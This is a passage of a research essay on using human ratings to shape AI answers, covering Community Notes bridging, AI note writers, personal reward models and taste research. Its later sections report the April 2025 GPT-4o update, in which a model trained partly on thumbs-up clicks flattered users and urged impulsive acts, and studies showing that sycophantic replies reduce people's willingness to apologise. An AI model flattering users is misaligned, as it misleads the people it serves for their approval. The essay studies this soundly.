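The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are numbers whose product is positive when the note suits the rater's side and negative when it suits the other side. The program infers these viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, so nobody has to declare a political position. It then uses the note term as the note's score.

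Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.5, the rater terms are all zero, and each rating is 1 (helpful) or 0 (not helpful).

| Note | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | Note term | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 | +0.5 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | +0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0 | −0.5 |

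For note A, the formula has to predict 1 for the larger camp and 0 for the smaller one:

0.5 + *note term* + *note viewpoint* = 1

0.5 + *note term* − *note viewpoint* = 0

Adding the two lines shows that Note A's note term is 0, so its note viewpoint must be 0.5. Note A is popular only because of who rated it. Both camps like Note B equally, so who rated it can't explain its popularity, and its extra approval has to go into the note term. In this example, the note term is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.5, regardless of the camps' sizes. A simple count of helpful ratings would rank A first, but bridging ranks B first.

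The method has a good record on factual disputes. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), an early study by Twitter staff, found that the selected notes did better on key measures than the alternatives tested, and that people who saw them were less likely to share the annotated posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines, in which 97% were entirely accurate.

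In the toast example, if the 80 people in the table are those who preferred the thank-you, then A is the thank-you, B is the mild joke about office coffee and C is the stapler line. Bridging removes the thank-you's advantage in numbers, but this doesn't help the stapler line, because both now score zero. The coffee joke wins, although it is nobody's favourite. That could be the right choice for a card the whole firm will send, but a private toast doesn't need the approval of both groups.

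### Notes by AI, ratings by people

Li and colleagues proposed that language models and volunteers both write notes for Community Notes, but that only people rate them. They argued that readers trust the system because of who rates the notes, regardless of who writes them. The ratings could also train the models. A reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a draft, calculate the resulting note term, and use it as the draft's score.

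X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026 the largest one, which the Community Notes team runs, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for display. Among posts with an approved note, 42% had received notes only from AI and 30% only from people. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), X also introduced a version in February in which the language model Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

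An outside test was less favourable to AI. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X. Raters approved 13% of its notes and 18% of those written by people, and rejected 1% and 4% respectively. Both gaps may partly reflect timing, since the AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and a note needs several ratings to be approved or rejected.

People still decide which notes X displays, but programs now decide much of what they get to judge. In the team's system, one model predicts which posts are likely to end up with an approved note and discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed before any drafting begins. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. After a note is published, another model tracks its ratings and can delete it after only three or four if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. This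 saves volunteers' time, and they can still write their own notes about any post. But the system can remove an unusual note before it gets the ten ratings it might have needed to win people over.

Li and colleagues warn of a related danger, that AI writers would converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style because it passes the bridging test. They suggest rewarding models for new approaches as well as for predicted approval, and relying on human writers for variety. Blandness matters little in a correction about vaccines, where readers want the facts and a source, but it would matter far more in a toast. A reward for novelty would help there only if the raters sometimes approved of the results.

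### A published default with personal settings

Most chatbot companies use a simpler division, in which the company writes the default and users can change parts of it. OpenAI publishes its part as the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave.

In 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people in different countries to rank possible answers to contentious requests, and compared their rankings with what its Model Spec implied. *Collective alignment* reports that the two mostly agreed, and that OpenAI revised the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. The participants advised, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which suggestions to accept.

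The October 2026 edition makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Within OpenAI's limits, a model should serve what people value and normally treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. If the man asks for something deadpan, the model should use that tone. If he gives no hint, it has to use its judgement, and OpenAI has removed much of the detailed style guidance that used to direct it. That may produce better toasts, but outsiders can examine a written rule about humour more easily than a trained habit.

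Users can also choose a preset general style for ChatGPT, and in November 2025 the options included Friendly, Candid, Quirky and Cynical. A preset is easy to understand and needs no record of the user's past, but it is imprecise for creative work, where the same person may want a cynical toast one day and a gentle letter of condolence a few days later.

Critics can fairly say that many people never open the settings, so in practice the company's taste decides. The company can reply that a chatbot must have some default, that people can criticize a published one, and that users can override it with a few words in a request. This reply works for people who know what they want, but a user who has never seen a deadpan toast is unlikely to ask for one.

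### Who chooses the rule?

Sometimes two users need one answer, and then even complete knowledge of their preferences leaves something to decide. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gives an example in which two people rate five options:

| Option | First person | Second person | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
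| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, but the first person would be miserable. Option D is best for whichever person is less satisfied. Both rules are well established, and the ratings can't show which one to use.

In an audit published in August, Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 1,200 cases in which the two rules conflicted, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings. When the request didn't say who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option straight away in 93% to 98% of cases, so users seldom got to choose the rule and might not have realised there was a choice.

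A second version of the request told the models to leave the trade-off to the users and consult them if reasonable methods gave different results. The models then made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 answers, which mainly shows that they follow a clear instruction. More usefully, they almost always explained which option each method would favour and asked which method the users wanted.

A third version let the model choose the rule. All three models always recommended something, but their recommendations differed. With the film ratings, Qwen picked the option with the highest total in 86% of cases, GPT in 58% and Claude in 40.5%. Every model applied both rules perfectly when Du named them, so lack of skill doesn't explain the differences. The models didn't have fixed policies either. In a separate check that left the choice of rule open, repeating an identical request changed the selected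 option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

Du's cases are simpler than most shared decisions because they involve only two people, who state their preferences as numbers and never discuss them. Two colleagues writing a toast together would probably argue about the stapler line first, and one might persuade the other.

Asking the users takes time, but a chatbot could save the question for real conflicts. When both people had the same favourite, the models could usually detect that there was no trade-off to settle. Even when instructed to consult, GPT recommended the shared favourite every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 83%. If the two colleagues' preferences do conflict, the chatbot could ask whether they want the toast that gets the most enthusiasm or the one that neither of them minds.

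## How well earlier users' votes predict the next user's judgement

A chatbot can ask users what kind of answer they want, but it usually has to write one first and guess what they will like. For a user it knows nothing about, the best evidence is how earlier users voted. After an 80 to 20 vote, following the majority suits 80% of similar users, but after a 52 to 48 vote it is little better than tossing a coin.

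Votes may split almost evenly because raters have firm and opposite tastes, or because they hardly care and choose almost at random. Learning more about the next user could help a chatbot a lot in the first case, but not in the second. One vote from each person isn't enough to tell which case applies.

### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Psychologists distinguish the two cases by asking people to judge the same things twice. A method that Johannes Hönekopp introduced for ratings of faces treats each rating as a sum:

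*rating* = *overall average* + *rater's generosity* + *shared liking* + *private liking* + *noise*

Generosity is high for people who give everything high marks. Shared liking is how much people in general prefer this item to others. Private liking is how much more or less one person likes it than the first three terms predict, and it stays the same from one session to the next. Noise is whatever changes between sessions, such as mood or attention.

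Suppose toasts get an average rating of 5 out of 10, people generally rate the stapler line two points lower, and the man, who is neither a generous nor a harsh rater, gives it a 9. The formula predicts a 3, six points below his rating. One rating isn't enough to tell whether that difference is personal taste or noise. If he rates the line again a week later, the difference is probably taste if he repeats the 9 and probably noise if he gives it a 3.

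Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and then repeat the task a week later. For the women who rated by their own taste, the terms had these variances (a variance is the average squared distance from the mean):

| | Shared liking | Private liking | Noise | Private share of taste |
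|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract paintings | 0.46 | 1.34 | 0.65 | 74% |
| Men's faces | 1.18 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 36% |

The last column gives private liking as a share of private and shared liking combined. That share rises to 79% for paintings and 44% for faces if generosity also counts as private taste. Without the second session, the study could not have distinguished noise from private liking, and the private share would have appeared to be 81% for paintings and 50% for faces.

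The same variances show how useful a crowd would be. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a prediction picks the item that a person will rate higher with this probability:

*chance of being right* = 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the prediction and the person's ratings. For the average of a very large crowd, *ρ* = √(shared liking / (shared liking + private liking + noise)). That gives 0.71 for faces and 0.43 for paintings, so the crowd would be right about 75% of the time for faces and 64% for paintings. Somebody who knew a woman's stable taste perfectly would be right about 85% of the time for faces and 83% for paintings, because noise makes the rest unpredictable. The crowd's average therefore achieves most of the possible improvement over guessing for faces, but less than half of it for paintings.

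Leder and colleagues also told some of the women to ignore their own taste and rate each item as other people would. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings. The women evidently knew which faces other people find attractive but were much less sure which abstract paintings others like. A developer who asks raters to guess what users in general would enjoy may therefore get poor guesses where tastes differ most.

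### What people agree about

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, compared five kinds of image. They correlated each person's ratings with the average of everybody else's, then averaged the results across people. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated the figures from the published data:

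| Kind of image | Average correlation with everyone else |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interior architecture | 0.40 |
| Exterior architecture | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

Squaring these correlations shows that other people's average rating accounts for about 72% of the variation in a typical person's ratings of faces, but only about 10% for artworks. Each person's own ratings were about equally consistent for every kind of image, so noise does not explain the difference. The way people use rating scales does not fully explain it either. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), agreement was also higher for faces and landscapes when people had to press keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen.

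Later results fit poorly with Vessel and colleagues' suggestion that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter to everyone's behaviour in similar ways, whereas buildings and paintings do not. If they are right, tastes in written answers should be mostly private, because all writing is man-made. Bruder and colleagues had 62 people rate recordings of 22 singers and expected the most agreement about lullabies and the least about opera, the most artificial style. Agreement was 0.51 for lullabies and 0.49 for opera, and lowest for pop songs, at 0.40. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* found almost the same agreement about films of dance (0.43) and landscapes (0.44) in one group of viewers, though the gap was wider in another. A developer would therefore have to measure agreement separately for toasts, poems and product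 names.

How closely people agree also depends on what they are asked. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people who judged the gender of unfamiliar faces agreed almost as closely with each other (0.79) as with their own earlier answers (0.87). When they judged how dominant the faces looked, they agreed less with each other (0.37) and with their own earlier answers (0.62). Similarly, raters might agree that the stapler line is short and dry but not that it is funny.

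A poll can give the same result when repeated and still predict individuals poorly. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports beauty ratings for a standard set of images. The average ratings from two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.976, but one rater's scores had a correlation of only about 0.40 with another's.

### When to follow the crowd

Other people's opinions can help someone predict their own enjoyment. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory studies that tested this. In one, 108 people rated pieces of music from many genres. In the other, people watched clips from short films, forecast how much they would enjoy the whole films, and watched them a week later. According to IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, a summary from Müller-Trede's business school, simple averages of other participants'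 judgements predicted a person's tastes accurately, and 10 to 15 opinions could be enough.

This works because a forecast contains errors as well as taste. Someone who has seen only a clip may misjudge the film, and averaging many judgements reduces such errors. But it also adds other people's tastes to the forecast. In Müller-Trede and colleagues' model, the benefit therefore depends on how well the person can already tell good options from bad ones, how varied the crowd is, and how closely its preferences match the person's own. The man knows whether he finds the stapler line funny on the screen, but he is less sure how he will feel while saying it to forty accountants. People who have given such toasts might help him predict that.

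Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, asked when a person should follow everyone and when only similar people. They used a public dataset of jokes, which suits the question well because 14,000 people had rated all 100 of them. The researchers divided these people into communities of 250 and pretended that each person had heard only between 5 and 75 of the jokes. Several strategies then predicted which joke the person would prefer in each of the 300 possible pairs among 25 others:

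- Follow the average rating of the whole community.
- Give more weight to people whose earlier ratings resembled this person's.
- Follow the ten most similar people.
- Copy the single most similar person.
- Copy a person chosen at random.

For people who had rated only a few jokes, the best strategies were to follow the whole community or everyone in it whose ratings were at least minimally similar to their own. One of these two strategies was best for more than four-fifths of people at the lowest level of experience, but for only about a tenth at the highest. Strategies that relied more heavily on similar people began to beat following the whole community after about 15 jokes. Copying the one person who seemed most similar did badly because a few shared ratings are poor evidence that two people have the same taste.

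Other people's ratings were weak predictors of how funny someone would find a joke. The average correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.11, and copying a random person gave the right answer about 54% of the time. By the bell-curve formula, the average of a very large crowd would be right about 61% of the time, slightly less often than for abstract paintings. Some of the disagreement may be noise, but this can't be measured because each person rated each joke only once.

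Accuracy also varied widely from person to person. When the simulated listeners had heard 25 jokes, the whole-community strategy was right more than 70% of the time for people with the most mainstream tastes, but worse than chance for those with the most unusual ones. Being in the minority over one toast does not put the man in that unusual group, since he may usually laugh at the same things as everyone else. The chatbot would need more of his ratings to determine how typical his tastes are.

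The system's task would also be harder than that of Analytis and colleagues' strategies. Everybody in their dataset had rated the same jokes, so comparing two people was easy. Two users of a chatbot may never see the same answer, so the system has to compare them by features of the answers, such as dryness or length, which adds further errors.

### How much weight one person's ratings deserve

A chatbot need not choose between the man's ratings and the crowd's. Suppose it wants to estimate how much he likes deadpan toasts, and he has rated *n* of them. It can combine the two averages:

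*estimate* = *w* × *own average* + (1 − *w*) × *crowd average*

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *noise variance* / *between-user variance*)

The noise variance measures how far one person's ratings of deadpan toasts scatter around that person's true liking for them. The between-user variance measures how much true liking differs between users.

The formula balances two kinds of error. The man's own average may be wrong because of noise, with an expected squared error of noise variance / *n*. The crowd's average may be wrong for him because his taste differs from other people's, with an expected squared error equal to the between-user variance. If the two errors are unrelated, the squared error of the combined estimate is

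*w*² × *noise variance* / *n* + (1 − *w*)² × *between-user variance*

and the formula for *w* makes this as small as possible. With a noise variance of 4, it gives these weights to the man's own ratings:

| His ratings so far | Between-user variance of 1 | Between-user variance of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Suppose earlier users rate deadpan toasts 3 on average and the man gives his first one 9. If users' tastes differ little, the chatbot should estimate his liking at 4.2, because a single 9 is more likely to be partly luck than a sign of very unusual taste. If their tastes differ a lot, it should estimate 6. After twelve ratings that average 9, the estimates rise to 7.5 and 8.5.

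When the between-user variance is 1, using only the user's first rating would have an expected squared error of 4, compared with 1 for using only the crowd's ratings and 0.8 for the best mixture of the two. After twelve ratings from the user, the error is 0.33 for the user's own average and 0.25 for the mixture, so the crowd's ratings still help a little.

The system can also compute the crowd average from people who resemble the man. Between-user variance is lower in that group, so his own ratings get less weight. But the system has to identify those people correctly, which was the difficulty with the jokes.

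A person's ratings are most informative when they are of the same item. In Leder and colleagues' data on paintings, noise was about half as large as private liking, so a person's first rating of a painting should get about two-thirds of the weight in predicting their second. A chatbot rarely has evidence this good, because it has to predict how a user will react to a line they have never read, perhaps from their ratings of emails and birthday cards.

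### Disagreement about generated answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected an unusually large number of opinions about each generated answer. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended requests that people sent to a chatbot, such as one for a metaphor about time. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the answers in each of 10 pairs, which produced 31,250 labels. Other datasets often have only about three raters per item, too few to show whether a 2–1 vote reflects a real majority.

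The raters often disagreed. For some pairs, their ratings were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A developer would learn very little about the next user from the majority's preference on such a pair.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. The scores matched the average ratings less well when raters disagreed about an answer and when they considered answers about equally good. The researchers conclude that current models handle contested answers badly.

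Some of that drop would have appeared even with good models. Answers that divide people tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, so there is little variation left to predict, and chance differences between samples of 25 raters matter more. The test also compares models with average ratings, so it can't show how well a model would predict what one user likes. No rater judged the same item twice, so the labels don't separate personal taste from noise.

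People who prefer different answers may still be happy with the same one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysians three answers to each request and let them accept as many as they liked. Three people judged each of the 107 requests. For 79% of the requests, at least two of the answers were each acceptable to a majority. Training on a single winner per request would discard the other acceptable answers.

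That percentage mostly reflects how lenient the raters were, so it is weak evidence of several distinct points of view. They accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of requests would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The finding still matters for choosing a default. A user who would have chosen the stapler line may find the thank-you usable, so the majority's choice can be acceptable to a user even when it fails to predict their favourite.

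### What personal reward models gain

Pooled reward models score answers the same way for everybody. Testing whether personal reward models beat them requires people who have each made many choices, and such people are rare. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark built from votes on Arena and from PRISM, an international survey of preferences. Only 131 of 13,383 Arena users remained after the researchers removed data unsuited to personalisation.

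Models trained on many users' pooled votes predict an individual user's choice better than chance. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that they picked the preferred answer 67% to 71% of the time for Arena users and about 63% of the time for PRISM users. A personal model could improve on that, but it cannot reach 100% because a person may judge the same answers differently on different occasions.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own judgements. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. If people have a fixed preference in every pair and express it with the same probability each time, that probability must be about 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a model with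 perfect knowledge of their tastes would then predict their choices correctly only about 80% of the time. The estimate is rough because the sample was small, but it suggests that a personal model could gain perhaps 10 or 15 percentage points over a pooled one, rather than 30.

Removing a few careless raters would not solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how much people's judgements of similar cases varied in a dataset about harmful content. Most people were more consistent than random answers would be, and inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, without a split into reliable and unreliable groups.

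Some personal models capture part of the possible gain. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each user by a few weights on shared scales, as Freedman's simulated juries do. With fewer than ten answers from a user, its method beat a pooled model by 10–15% on a standard measure of how well a model separates preferred answers from rejected ones. A separate model for each user did badly because it could not learn from other people. This fits the weighting formula, in which a person's first few ratings are useful mainly when combined with the crowd's.

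Other attempts gained little or nothing. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 raters of text summaries into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three were close to guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against grouping users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reported mixed results from adding user profiles to the training of reward models. On lifestyle questions, the profiles lowered a small model's accuracy from 71.2% to 68.6% and raised a larger model's from 57.5% to 60.3%. Each subject had about a thousand test cases or fewer, so changes of this size could partly be due to chance.

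*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), which appeared at the end of November, gives a more optimistic estimate. It uses about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, tables, emoji and other features, and how much these preferences differ. Accuracy mattered most on average. Tastes in style varied widely. The typical user slightly favoured emoji, for example, but 46% of users disliked them.

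The researchers then simulated a thousand users and had a program choose among ten models' answers to each request. The baseline was to always use the model that suited the average user best. A program given only the request and the average user's tastes beat this baseline 54% of the time, and one also given each user's tastes beat it 65% of the time. Learning each user's tastes from 40 choices per user closed 58% of the gap in satisfaction between the two programs.

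These figures probably overstate what a chatbot could achieve today. The program first had to generate ten answers and read them all. When it had to choose a model in advance, using only what it had learned from 40 choices, it won just 53% of the time. The users were also simulated, with tastes that never changed. The researchers treated every vote as if it came from a new person, so some of what they counted as lasting differences between users may have been the same people wanting different things on different days, as they acknowledge. The psychology experiments solve this problem with a second rating session.

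Real users have been less enthusiastic about personalised answers. In the main experiment of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the ordinary one 42%, and otherwise called the two about equal. When the instructions told the model to use personal information wherever it could, people preferred the personalised answer 35% of the time and the ordinary one 49%. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people judged 54.6% of personalised answers to be no better than generic ones.

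These experiments do not contradict Fradkin and colleagues' simulation. Knowing that someone dislikes emoji is directly useful for writing an answer, but knowing the person's job and recent holidays often is not. The man would probably not want a toast for Ruth that mentioned his own trip to Portugal. The experiments show that knowing facts about a user is different from knowing what the user will like. Developers who use language models to judge the results may miss this, because in both papers such judges overrated personalised answers.

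*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked AI models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry method and 0.43 using the Elo method. People's tastes don't depend on the ranking method, so at least one of these figures must largely reflect the method. One person's votes are also few for ranking many models. Noise can therefore look like personal taste, and the 0.04 correlation isn't enough to conclude that the overall ranking is useless to individuals.

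### When voters see each other's votes

A vote is also a poor guide to the next user's judgement if it doesn't express the voter's own taste. Condorcet's theorem requires independent votes, and two large experiments show what happens when people can see what others chose.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between them came from chance and from people influencing each other.

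Visible download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and they made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. The effect was stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads. The songs that visitors judged best without seeing counts seldom did very badly, and those they judged worst seldom did very well, but songs in between could finish at almost any rank. One song ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one group that saw them and 40th in another.

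When visitors can see past downloads, those downloads predict what the next visitor will download, partly because seeing them influences the choice. They are a worse guide to what the same visitor would have liked without seeing them. A developer who wants to know whether people enjoy the thank-you should therefore not show them that 80% of earlier users chose it.

A single vote can influence later ones. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a news website where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one artificial upvote, gave others one downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. The artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because other users tended to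 correct them.

Most votes used to train chatbots avoid this problem. Paid raters normally judge answers without seeing other people's choices, and so do Arena's visitors. But hiding votes doesn't make raters fully independent if they all follow the same written instructions.

### When tastes or users change

Even independent votes become less useful over time. Suppose the hundred people who judged Ruth's toast voted two years ago and preferred the thank-you by 80 to 20. A hundred newer users prefer the stapler line by 60 to 40, perhaps because they are younger or tired of warm toasts by chatbots. If the developer pools all 200 votes, the thank-you still wins by 120 to 80, although most current users would choose the stapler line.

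The man's own ratings age too. Suppose his liking for deadpan toasts drifts at random, so that after *t* years its expected squared change is *t* × *d*. A rating that is *t* years old then has an error variance of about

*noise variance* + *t* × *d*

as a guide to what he likes now. With a noise variance of 4 and *d* equal to 1, a four-year-old rating has an error variance of 8 and is worth about half as much as a fresh one. The developer faces the same trade-off as with Freedman's simulated juries, where dropping old members kept the jury up to date but made it smaller. If tastes change slowly, it is better to keep the old ratings and give them less weight than to throw them away.

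Some changes in a user's preferences are temporary. Fradkin and colleagues give the example of a user who usually likes detailed explanations but asks for a short one today. Ignoring the request would make today's answer too long, but treating it as a lasting change of taste would make tomorrow's answers too short. The system should follow the current request and change the user's record only if such requests keep coming.

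The answers also change. The votes in Fradkin and colleagues' data date from the summers of 2024 and 2025, and they warn that such data go out of date quickly because newer models are much better. A vote between two old toasts shows which one people preferred at the time, but not whether either would beat what a chatbot can write now. Developers can check for this by showing pairs of new answers to a small random sample of current users and measuring how often the model trained on older votes predicts their choices. If it was right 70% of the time last year and is right only 60% of the time now, the old votes need less weight, even if there are millions of them.

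## Whether a user's approval shows that an answer served the user

Predicting what a user will approve of is useful only if approval is a sign that the answer helped them. Suppose the man also writes a nine-minute speech for Ruth's party and asks the chatbot whether it is any good. The chatbot calls it moving and tells him not to change a word. He is delighted and clicks thumbs up, but at the party the guests start looking at their phones after three minutes.

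His click recorded his approval on first reading. His considered judgement is what he would think of the answer after reflecting on it and learning the consequences. He would probably think the chatbot should have told him to cut the speech. The benefit is what the answer did for him, whether or not he notices. If the guests hide their boredom and clap, he may believe for years that he got good advice.

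Mill argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances best, so the man's click is good evidence that he enjoyed the reply. It is weaker evidence that the reply was right about the speech, because he asked for an opinion on something he found hard to judge himself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how far approval can mislead when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering people who need correction or criticism. On Sunday the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the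 previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It gave no weights, but a simple version of the mechanism would be

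*total reward* = (1 − *w*) × *main score* + *w* × *thumbs score*

Suppose a frank reply about the speech has a main score of 0.7 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while a flattering reply has 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.1, the frank reply has the higher combined score, 0.68 to 0.63. Raising *w* to 0.3 puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.69 to 0.64, because its higher thumbs score then outweighs its lower main score.

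The clicks may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI did not report testing each change separately for its effect on sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in general. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

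Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call".

The episode counts against majority approval as well as individual approval. OpenAI pooled many people's clicks and trained one model for everybody. If 60 users in 100 reward flattery, the 40 who would have rejected it get it too. Letting each user decide would spare those 40, but the other 60 would still get bad advice they like. The testers' doubts give some support to using qualified judges, though several testers were more worried about tone and style.

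OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good, and to try some models on volunteers first. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. ChatGPT later offered that choice through preset styles. These changes give expert testers more power over what OpenAI releases and give users more power over how a model behaves after release.

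### What flattering advice does to people

OpenAI's accounts don't include measurements of how flattery affected users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested its effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided against the poster, but participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them.

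Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. After supportive replies, people were surer that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

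People who believed a reply came from an AI rated it lower than those who believed a person had written the same words, but the reply influenced both groups about equally.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they compared flattery with disapproval. For the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, a preprint with the same title) instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves.

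Whether supportive replies did harm also depends on who was right. For the imagined disputes, the researchers relied on the forum's verdict, so they used a crowd's judgement to assess what individuals approved of. They had no verdict for the live chats, where they had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. Someone who had done nothing wrong gained nothing by becoming more willing to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later made peace. Still, the imagined disputes show that people can give higher ratings to advice that leads them away from what most outsiders think they should do.

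### When is agreement inappropriate?

If the man's speech is good, the chatbot should say so. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta dated October 2026, therefore count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needs correction, qualification or resistance. They decide this in three steps:

1. A label records how well evidence supports the claim. It may be valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or an unverifiable report of personal experience.
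2. A language model places the answer in one of seven classes, from strong challenge to explicit validation.
3. Fixed rules combine the two. Endorsing an invalid claim is inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid one is inappropriate pushback.

The language model's verdicts matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 answers, and the agreed verdict of five experienced annotators on 93% of another 99. In all 24 disagreements with the authors, the model marked an answer as faulty that most of them had accepted.

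The judges in this study are therefore the researchers who wrote the categories, the model that applies them and the few people who checked its work. They are a form of qualified judge, and the user's approval does not affect their verdict. Few people would object to this method when the claim is that vaccines cause autism, but it is more open to dispute when the claim is about who behaved badly in a quarrel.

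Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this method to find out whether human raters reward flattery. For three sets of ratings, they calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable:

| Ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid raters imagining that they had made the request | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
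| Chatbot Arena: visitors to the site | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
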